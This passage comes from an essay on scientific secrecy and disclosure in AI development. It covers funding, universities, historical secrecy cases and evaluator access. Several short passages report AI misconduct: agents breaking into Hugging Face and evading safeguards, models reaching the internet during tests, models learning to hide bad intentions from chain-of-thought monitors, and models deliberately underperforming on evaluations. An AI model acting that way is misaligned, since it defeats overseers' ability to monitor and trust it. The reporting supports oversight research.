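Publishing is one way for a project to gain credibility. OpenCog's public code let outsiders check that Goertzel's group had built something, and it qualified the project for modest funding through Google's Summer of Code, which paid students to work on open-source software. Goertzel's later company, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million in December 2017, during a cryptocurrency boom, by selling digital tokens for a planned market in AI services. The sale is therefore poor evidence that investors would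 pay for a published AGI design. At MIRI, secrecy left small donors with little research to judge.

Famous founders can raise far more without explaining their methods. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, while publishing almost nothing about its research. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence. Nolan reports that it raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion.

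Investors knew what Sutskever and Silver could do partly because both had published important papers at earlier jobs. Their companies can now raise money while keeping their work secret because the founders' previous employers let them publish. Someone who spends a whole career in closed laboratories may find this harder, though a senior job at a well-known company is also a strong recommendation.

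Openness can attract investors. Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, on a promise to build leading open models in the United States. It planned to release model weights but keep most of its data and training process private. The investors were therefore funding open weights, and the company could still profit from keeping its design secret.

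A laboratory with a rich owner doesn't need to convince outside investors. Google's money allowed DeepMind to publish freely for years before it had much to sell. DeepMind's leaders still wanted to leave Google, and Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) recounts that they got the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making the laboratory independent. Google did not let them go. The drawback of Google's ownership became clear later, when Google needed DeepMind's research for its own products and the laboratory restricted its papers.

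These examples can't show whether secrecy or openness brings in more money. Secretive startups that fail to raise money usually disappear unnoticed, and so do unknown groups that publish a design and get no response, so the examples are a biased sample. The founders also differ in fame and raised money in very different markets. A fair comparison would need similar groups that sought money at about the same time, including those that failed. The examples show only that a founder whom investors already trust doesn't need to publish to raise money, and that publishing doesn't guarantee much money for anyone else.

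### What universities lose

The old arrangement also benefited universities, which lost many of their best researchers to companies but could still teach and build on the papers those researchers published. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) warned that researchers moving to industry could leave too few to do AI research in the public interest. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that researchers produced less novel and less cited work the longer they stayed in industry. The study counted only published work, so the decline could be because researchers had fewer new ideas or because employers kept new ideas secret.

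Companies now account for a smaller share of published AI research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that, at five major conferences from 2014 to 2024, the share of papers with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding had declined 14% since 2020, even as such papers drew more attention from other researchers. Universities have probably lost more than these counts show. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers but were less likely to explain in them how the most advanced models worked.

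When companies keep their training methods secret, students are among the first to suffer. A doctoral student who learns only published methods may graduate without knowing how leading companies train their models, and have to learn this after joining one. Detailed reports such as DeepSeek's help, but teachers can't tell how much the published methods differ from the secret ones.

AI-based research on proprietary models is also harder to replicate. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links such research to the wider difficulty scientists have in reproducing one another's results. If a company changes or withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that used it. Even while the model is available, an outsider who gets a surprising result can't check whether it comes from the training data, the architecture or a hidden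 filter.

Academics find it harder to choose useful problems when companies don't publish their designs. They may spend years on a question that a company has already answered in private, or study the weaknesses of an architecture that the leading models no longer use. This affects safety research too, because a method for monitoring one kind of model may not work on another.

Universities do have some advantages over companies. *Choose Your Weapon* (2023) recommends that academics try ideas that "shouldn't work", because they lose less than a company would if an experiment fails and can still learn from it. Deep learning came from researchers who kept working on neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to give up. Academics who choose to work on ideas that companies have dismissed also have less need to know those companies' secrets.

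Publishing more would not solve the shortage of computing power. Zhang said that one of the most common complaints from Stanford researchers was having too little computing power for their doctoral work, and Stanford is richer than most universities. Its students could look for mistakes in the theory of a published AGI design, but they would need outside help to test the design at full scale.

Companies share an interest in preventing this decline because they hire the people universities train. But any company can hire those graduates whether or not it publishes, and a company that publishes gives its methods to rivals. A rule that applied to all companies could spread this disadvantage among them, whereas a single developer that published its design to support universities would bear it alone.

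## Has scientific secrecy worked before?

AI companies withhold methods mostly to stay ahead of competitors. In other fields, scientists and governments have withheld results because they feared what an enemy or a careless laboratory might do with them. Three well-documented cases involve nuclear fission, public-key cryptography and a modified bird flu virus.

### Szilard's request

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, those two could break up two more atoms, and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and disliked secrecy on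 principle.

In January 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The next question was whether the splitting, called fission, released more neutrons. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs from letters and interviews how Leo Szilard tried to keep the answer from Germany. Only two groups were doing the necessary experiment, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi were working, and the other led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris.

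Fermi answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris describing his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French announced that fission releases neutrons.

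By then Germany had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's papers. Szilard's friends won support from physicists in Britain and Washington and from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. They also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. At the end of March they cabled Paris. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. A day or so later he said he would publish.

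He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. An American news release had also convinced him that the secret was already out, though the release described only a harmless side effect of fission. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all.

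On 22 April 1939 a French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look realistic. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research. The secrecy plan failed because of one refusal, although nearly everyone Szilard's friends approached had agreed to it.

### The American system of 1940

A second attempt succeeded after war broke out. The American government didn't want to run it, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began to organise this through a committee of the National Research Council. Journal editors sent him papers on fission, and his committee circulated them by mail. It approved harmless papers for publication and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers.

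Breit planned to eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates, so that authors could still get credit for being first. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. Within weeks the system covered American fission research, about 18 months before the United States entered the war.

The committee started too late to stop every sensitive paper. On 15 June a team at Berkeley published its discovery of neptunium without seeing the connection to fission. Neptunium decays into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Louis Turner at Princeton had just predicted this route to a bomb in a paper that Szilard persuaded him to withhold. In 1946 the *Physical Review* printed many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium. An article in APS News (2024) leaves open whether the journal's editor waited for official clearance.

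Stopping publication can itself reveal a secret project. The New York Review of Books, drawing on the historian David Holloway, reports that the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942, Flerov wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, though it isn't clear how much the letter achieved. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to prevent that inference.

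Ord gives a second example of secrecy drawing attention to a secret. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, partly to show scientists what they could now discuss. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor. The government removed that sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

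Secrecy also slowed the Americans down. Britain sent them a report of its latest work on a bomb, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The scientists learned what was in it only after a physicist from the British project flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

### Did the graphite measurement matter?

The best-known claim that secrecy changed the war concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low value of 3.0 millibarns. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but Columbia's George Pegram eventually persuaded him.

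In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured neutron absorption in graphite at 7.5 millibarns, with an uncertainty of 1. German calculations put the limit for a working reactor at 7.8, which was within his margin of error, so he concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water and never got enough. Weart thought the war might conceivably have gone differently if Columbia had published its own measurement for graphite.

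Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give a different account of the German decision. Bothe's figure was too high partly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. His colleague Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought making purer carbon was practically impossible.

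In January 1940, Germany lost access to American petroleum coke, the best raw material for graphite, and it needed its other coke for steel. Even the Americans struggled to make graphite pure enough. They succeeded after finding unusually pure coke from one Pennsylvania oil company and giving a manufacturer top-priority orders.

| Graphite | Neutron absorption, corrected with modern data (millibarns) | Boron or equivalent impurities (parts per million) |
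|---|---|---|
| German, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American, widely available in 1940 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American, made specially for the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

Park and colleagues' evidence weakens the case that the American decision to withhold Fermi's measurement mattered, though they do not discuss that decision. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German project, had already predicted a value of 3 millibarns in 1939. If Fermi's measurement had been published, it would have supported Heisenberg's prediction, and Bothe might then have suspected his sample instead of carbon itself. Germany could have begun looking for better graphite a year earlier, but it would still have lacked the coke to make it.

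Soviet physicists provided a partial test of what publication would have done when they published the moderating properties of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940. Ord finds no sign that the Germans noticed, though they might have paid more attention to Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize. A study by Katja Grace, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project was far behind for other reasons. Secrecy had at least one unwanted effect, since the British also wrongly dismissed graphite until the Americans corrected them.

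### Public-key cryptography

In the second case, one organisation had a discovery to itself and could keep it secret without anyone else's agreement. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armies and embassies spent heavily on delivering these keys. In January 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could publish one key for locking messages and keep another key secret for unlocking them. But Ellis couldn't find a mathematical method to do this.

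Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, whereas working out the primes from their product is very hard. A toy version uses the primes 3 and 11, whose product is 33. Anyone can lock the number 4 by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33:

$$4^3=64,\qquad 64\bmod 33=31$$

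The receiver unlocks it with a private exponent, 7, which is easy to calculate only for someone who knows the two primes:

$$31^7\bmod 33=4$$

An eavesdropper can't find the private exponent in any reasonable time if the primes are hundreds of digits long. In early 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method that let two people agree on a secret key over an open line.

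GCHQ told its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), but otherwise kept the discoveries secret until December 1997. By then, the same ideas had been public for about twenty years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in November 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced a method like Cocks's in 1977. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had started on the same problem in 1974. None of them knew about the British work.

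GCHQ lost the credit by keeping its methods secret and gained little, because it made no practical use of them at the time. The public later used such methods to protect online payments and much other internet traffic. GCHQ had kept them secret because codes that outsiders can't break make spying harder, but secrecy delayed that problem by a few years at most.

The NSA then tried to restrain academic cryptographers. In July 1977 one of its employees wrote to the engineering society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, warning that publishing such work might break arms-export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests.

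In 1981 a study group that included academics and a representative of the NSA recommended a voluntary system. Researchers would send papers to the agency before publication, and it could ask them to change or withhold a paper but couldn't compel them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary and would harm research. Many researchers cooperated, and the agency objected to few papers.

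The system had little chance of containing public-key cryptography, which had been public for several years. It also depended on everyone who saw a paper keeping it secret. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its employee Merkle. Xerox agreed, but a reviewer passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### The H5N1 experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people with confirmed infections, though doctors had probably missed many mild cases. It rarely spread from person to person. Two laboratories tested whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, using ferrets because they catch and pass on flu much as people do.

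Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam put three mutations into the H5N1 bird flu virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times, until it spread through the air between cages. The viruses that spread shared only five changes to their proteins. In Wisconsin, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus, creating a hybrid that also spread through the air. The ferrets that caught either virus through the air survived.

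The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked both journals to publish the general findings without the methods or the exact mutations. It feared that someone could use the details to start a pandemic. The board had no legal power over the journals, but both were willing to leave out the details if the government found a way to share them with scientists who needed them.

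Nobody found a workable way in time to share the details with only the people who needed them. Health officials in countries with infected poultry wanted the list of mutations so that they could watch for them, but a sharing system would have needed rules on who qualified and a way around laws on exports and public records. Fouchier had also described his main result at a conference in Malta that September. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

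The American board reconsidered at the end of March, after both teams had revised and clarified their papers. It now judged that the papers wouldn't immediately enable dangerous misuse. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his revised paper abroad, and it granted one in April. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

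The request to redact therefore delayed publication of the methods by about six months at most. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. It gave governments time to write new rules for this research, but it also postponed work that the researchers considered useful for vaccines and surveillance. Nobody has shown that the pause prevented an attack or an accident.

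### When secrecy bought time

| Withheld result | Kept secret from | Who found or published it next | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | German scientists, July 1940 | 2 months |
| The same | May 1940 | British scientists, early 1941 | 8 months or so |
| The same | May 1940 | Soviet spies, 1943 | About 3 years |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
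| Cocks's method | November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Williamson's method | January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |
| H5N1 methods | December 2011 | The original authors, May and June 2012 | 4½ to 6 months |

Secrets lasted longer when few people were looking for them. In the early 1970s hardly anyone outside governments did research in cryptography, so GCHQ's ideas stayed secret for years even though a good mathematician needed only pencil and paper to find them. Once several academics became interested, they soon found the rest. Plutonium was harder to keep secret because physicists in several countries were already working on uranium by 1940.

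Early agreement mattered too. Szilard asked Joliot-Curie before anyone had published the crucial number, and he might have succeeded if Fermi or another leading scientist had signed the letter. The biosecurity board intervened after the experiments, a conference talk and the submission of both papers. By then many people knew the secret, and the authors had careers and reputations at stake.

The cost of using an idea delayed rivals even after they had it. German scientists worked out the plutonium route two months after Turner, but they never got a working reactor. Ord puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. The programme employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. About 8% of the money went on scientific research, and most of the rest went on building and running factories. It is therefore easy to credit secrecy with delays that were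 mostly due to expense.

### How AI compares

AI meets the first condition poorly. Many companies and universities work on similar problems, and three Chinese companies produced reasoning models within about four months of OpenAI's. The GCHQ case suggests that a single group can keep an unfamiliar idea secret for years, but only while few others are pursuing similar ideas. An AGI designer could expect similar secrecy only for an approach that the rest of the field had dismissed or overlooked.

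Agreement would also be difficult. An AI company today might refuse for much the same reasons as Joliot-Curie: it needs money, doubts that competitors will keep their promises, and thinks the secret is already out. Breit could point to German victories in Europe to persuade people, and all the researchers he needed were in one country. AI companies are willing to keep their own secrets to protect their profits, but they also want to profit from selling the resulting systems, and competitors then learn what is possible.

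Ideas in AI are nearly as easy to copy as those in cryptography. DeepSeek's formula for scoring answers fits on one line. But a large training run is expensive, so a copied design is of limited use to those who can't carry one out, just as knowing the plutonium route is of limited use to a country without factories. Training also requires advanced chips, which are to some extent the equivalent of pure graphite or enriched uranium.

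Unlike those materials, chips have many legitimate uses, and people can rent them by the hour. The computing needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve. The resources needed to make a bomb fell too, but more slowly. Wartime engineers gave up on enriching uranium with centrifuges, but small teams made the method work after the war with fairly minor changes, and it became about 50 times as efficient as the other approaches. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's draft treaty assumes for AI, a fiftyfold gain takes about three and a half years.

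Silence would probably reveal less in AI than it did to Flerov. He didn't know whether any country was seriously trying to build a bomb, whereas it is public knowledge that several companies are trying to build AGI. A competitor could still learn something if a company suddenly stopped publishing on one kind of architecture.

### Reasons to distrust the analogies

Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about computer security applies to other fields too, because a field's customs and favourite phrases reflect assumptions about who benefits from knowledge. Security researchers, for example, like to say that disclosure lets users decide for themselves, but this helps only if users can do something about the danger. In biology, publishing how to make a virus more dangerous helps defenders less if nobody can make a vaccine against it. These differences affect whether secrecy is desirable as well as whether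 it is possible.

Ord is more willing to learn from the atomic bomb, since five major powers tried to build one at about the same time and their different results make a rough natural experiment. But he treats the case as a source of hints about possible dangers and strategies. He expects AI to develop differently because the bomb was a weapon, governments ran the projects, and the world was on the brink of total war in 1939.

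The cases are also a biased sample. Historians can study GCHQ's secret because the agency chose to reveal it, but they can't count secrets that nobody rediscovered or admitted to. This could make secrecy look less effective than it is. On the other hand, people credit famous secrets with changing history, and the graphite measurement shows that such a claim can last for decades before someone checks the materials.

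Szilard also knew which government he wanted to keep the results from, so he could send them to trusted laboratories elsewhere. An AGI designer who fears careless developers may find it harder to decide whom to trust, because a developer that seems careful may become careless once it has the design and a competitor close behind.

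## What can developers disclose without giving away the design?

The American biosecurity board wanted the bird flu papers published without their methods, but nobody found a workable way to share the methods with only the people who needed them. AI developers should find it easier to separate what they publish from what they withhold, because much of what the public needs to know about a system isn't part of its design.

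Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He thought developers could fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about what it can do. Outsiders could correct this bias. He also welcomed openness about goals, which should help projects whose aims many people share.

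| Information | What an outsider can check with it | What a rival can copy from it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and safety rules | Whether the developer keeps its promises | Nothing technical |
| Safety methods | Whether a safeguard has obvious gaps | The safeguard, and sometimes a way to make models more useful |
| Test results | Whether a model has reached a stated level of danger, if the outsider can repeat the test | A target to aim for |
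| Capability measured over time | How fast the developer is progressing | Hints about which kind of research is paying off |
| Incidents | Whether safeguards failed in practice | Mistakes to avoid |
| Training methods | Whether training might reward bad behaviour | Much of the design |

Safety methods can be more useful to a rival than Bostrom's conclusion suggests. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on goals that are hard to write down. People compare pairs of the system's attempts, a second model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the system is trained to score well with that second model. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI then used the method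 to build ChatGPT. The method made models easier to direct, as the safety researchers had intended, and much easier to sell.

Outsiders can rely on published test results only to the extent that they can repeat the tests. The day after GPT-6 Astra launched, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of the model's published scores and was still changing others. The changes may have been correct, but readers can't verify that from the scores alone.

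A developer should want its rivals to learn from its incident reports. OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models reaching the public internet during cybersecurity tests, partly because of how the tests were set up. Other testers can check their own setups for the same fault without learning anything about how OpenAI trains its models. A hostile reader might learn from such a report how to get around a safeguard, so a developer may need to fix the weakness before describing it.

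Companies can also leave things out of these reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it was responsible. That September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman, citing new evidence that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards had been larger than OpenAI had disclosed.

Training methods are the hardest to disclose in part, but a developer can still share some facts about them. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for writing down bad intentions could teach it to hide them and keep misbehaving. Outsiders who rely on a model's chain of thought therefore need to know whether its developer trained it to keep certain things out of that text. The developer can answer in one sentence, and a rival would learn almost nothing from it.

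### What companies publish now

OpenAI set the pattern for current practice in March 2023 with its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The report gave GPT-4's scores on many exams, described its risks at length, and disclosed that it was a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, including the model's size, or about the hardware, training compute, training method or how it had put together the data. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

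Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would become more important later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly. OpenAI's stated safety concerns and its commercial interests both favored publishing less, so an outsider couldn't tell how much it would have published without competitors.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company builds its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the researchers added harder questions and scored some companies for the first time. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about training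 data, computing, and how their models affect people after release.

Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, similarly found in 2026 that the most advanced models were now the least transparent and that companies disclosed little about how they had trained them, according to Anews. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on information sharing, based on ten indicators. One got a B+, two got a B−, and the other six got a D+ or lower.

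Chinese developers of open-weight models publish much more about their designs. DeepSeek's report on V3 states that the model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and explains how the team trained it with less precise arithmetic to save computing power and divided the work among 2,048 chips. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a change to the training procedure that kept the trillion-parameter model stable through 15.5 trillion tokens. Such instability was one reason Meta's engineers had to keep restarting OPT-175B's training by hand, so the report could save another developer weeks of work.

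Yet DeepSeek scored 32 on the transparency index and Alibaba 26, compared with 35 for OpenAI and 46 for Anthropic. The index gives credit for disclosing many things besides the design, such as who labelled the data and how the company responds to misuse. A developer can therefore publish most of a design and still tell the public little about its risks. It should also be possible to inform the public about the risks while keeping most of the design private, although no leading company has come close to doing so.

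### OpenAI's perplexity scores

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed a number that would show how far a developer had got without showing how. His post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI, gives scores for the company's models since GPT-3.5. They measure how well each model predicts text that it didn't see in training. If the text has $N$ tokens and the model gave a probability of $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its log-perplexity is

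$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

The perplexity is $e^L$, which can be read as the effective number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 |
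| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

The right-hand column assumes natural logarithms, as is usual. The scores are so low because OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

Pachocki said that publishing the scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Rivals can learn more from the graph than where OpenAI stands. In the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, the scores hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then began to improve with GPT-5.3. He concluded that until late 2025, OpenAI's progress had come almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining, the initial stage. A rival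 could conclude that pretraining is worth investing in again. Pachocki attributed the sharp improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing, but he didn't describe the research.

Like the graphs OpenAI published with o1, these scores give rivals a hint about which research directions are promising. They may also make rivals more anxious, and in some models of a race, developers take less care when they know a competitor's capability. But rivals would still have to work out how to reach 0.76.

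Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them would cross until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to current chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then set another limit and another milestone. PYMNTS pointed out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

Different companies' scores aren't comparable, because developers test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total log loss of 800. If the first model's developer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is $800/1{,}000=0.8$. If the second model's developer splits it into 800 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is $800/800=1.0$. The second model looks much worse even though it predicts the file equally well.

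Dividing by the number of bytes solves this problem, because the file has the same number of bytes for everyone:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{800}{4{,}000\times\ln 2}\approx 0.29$$

Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this measure for future comparisons. Microsoft could already compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's, because MAI-2 divides text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test. MAI-2 scored 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies don't have OpenAI's internal code, and publishing it so that everyone could check the scores would give away a valuable asset. Anyone could check scores on a public test, but developers could also train on it.

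Even if perplexity scores were perfectly comparable, they would miss much of a model's capability. Pachocki acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. If Mowshowitz is right about the years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that period's progress, including the arrival of reasoning models. A developer at the limit could keep improving its model through later stages of training.

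No one knows how low the score can go, either, because some of the text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that near the lowest possible score, smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability, which would make it hard to choose a safe limit. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had little text to test on.

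Mowshowitz still thought other companies should publish their scores, at first just to show how quickly each company's models were improving. He suspected that Anthropic might have to wait until at least 14 December, because American securities law restricts what it can say after an initial public offering. So a developer may have legal reasons to stay silent even when the information would help rivals very little.

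### Showing the details to a few people

A developer can show outsiders things that it wouldn't publish. Bostrom expected some developers to choose the audiences they considered most constructive. This would also let a developer choose its critics. People who trust experts might welcome a selected audience, because a public argument can produce "more heat than light". Others would object that decisions this important shouldn't be left to programmers, executives and officials with interests of their own.

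Companies disclose most often to outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions of models, versions without some of the safeguards, and in some cases the full chain of thought. With the chain of thought, evaluators could look for signs that a model was deliberately doing badly on a test, which its answers alone might not show.

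Some checks are too expensive for outsiders to run. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what a malicious user could do with it. Few others have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI showed outside evaluators its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It changed parts of the experiment in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. The evaluators could check the reasoning, but they had to trust that OpenAI had reported the results correctly.

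An evaluator can also publish a verdict without publishing the evidence. Anthropic gave METR confidential material about its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim, and rivals learned little about Claude from the review. The same approach could help with the dispute over Astra's recurrent depth. An evaluator could confirm Pachocki's statement that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's without OpenAI having to publish the architecture.

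To do this, the evaluator would have to see the architecture, which METR's staff could not do at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as checking the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

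Evaluators also have secrets, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect them. If a developer sees the test questions, for example, it could train its next model to pass, and the result would no longer mean much.

Special hardware might let an evaluator test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a report on using enclaves, protected parts of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. For example, an enclave can compare two people's wealth and reveal only who is richer, provided both agree in advance on the public code it will run. Testing an AI model is harder because the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it both contain trade secrets,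 so neither side can inspect everything the enclave will run. Even if this problem is solved, the method is better suited to testing a finished model than to answering questions about how its developer trained it.

### Who decides what evaluators can publish?

An evaluator with access to trade secrets may not be free to report what it finds. In September 2026, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

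Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have changed its position towards some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

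Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For firms it hadn't worked with before, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removed confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major cuts.

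OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it more power than that. The excerpts it published in November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing research based on their work. They also defined the outputs of unreleased models, and anything evaluators discovered by using those models, as confidential. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability before launch therefore needed permission to tell anyone. One excerpt let researchers freely publish what they learned from publicly available versions, but those versions have the safeguards that evaluators sometimes need to remove.

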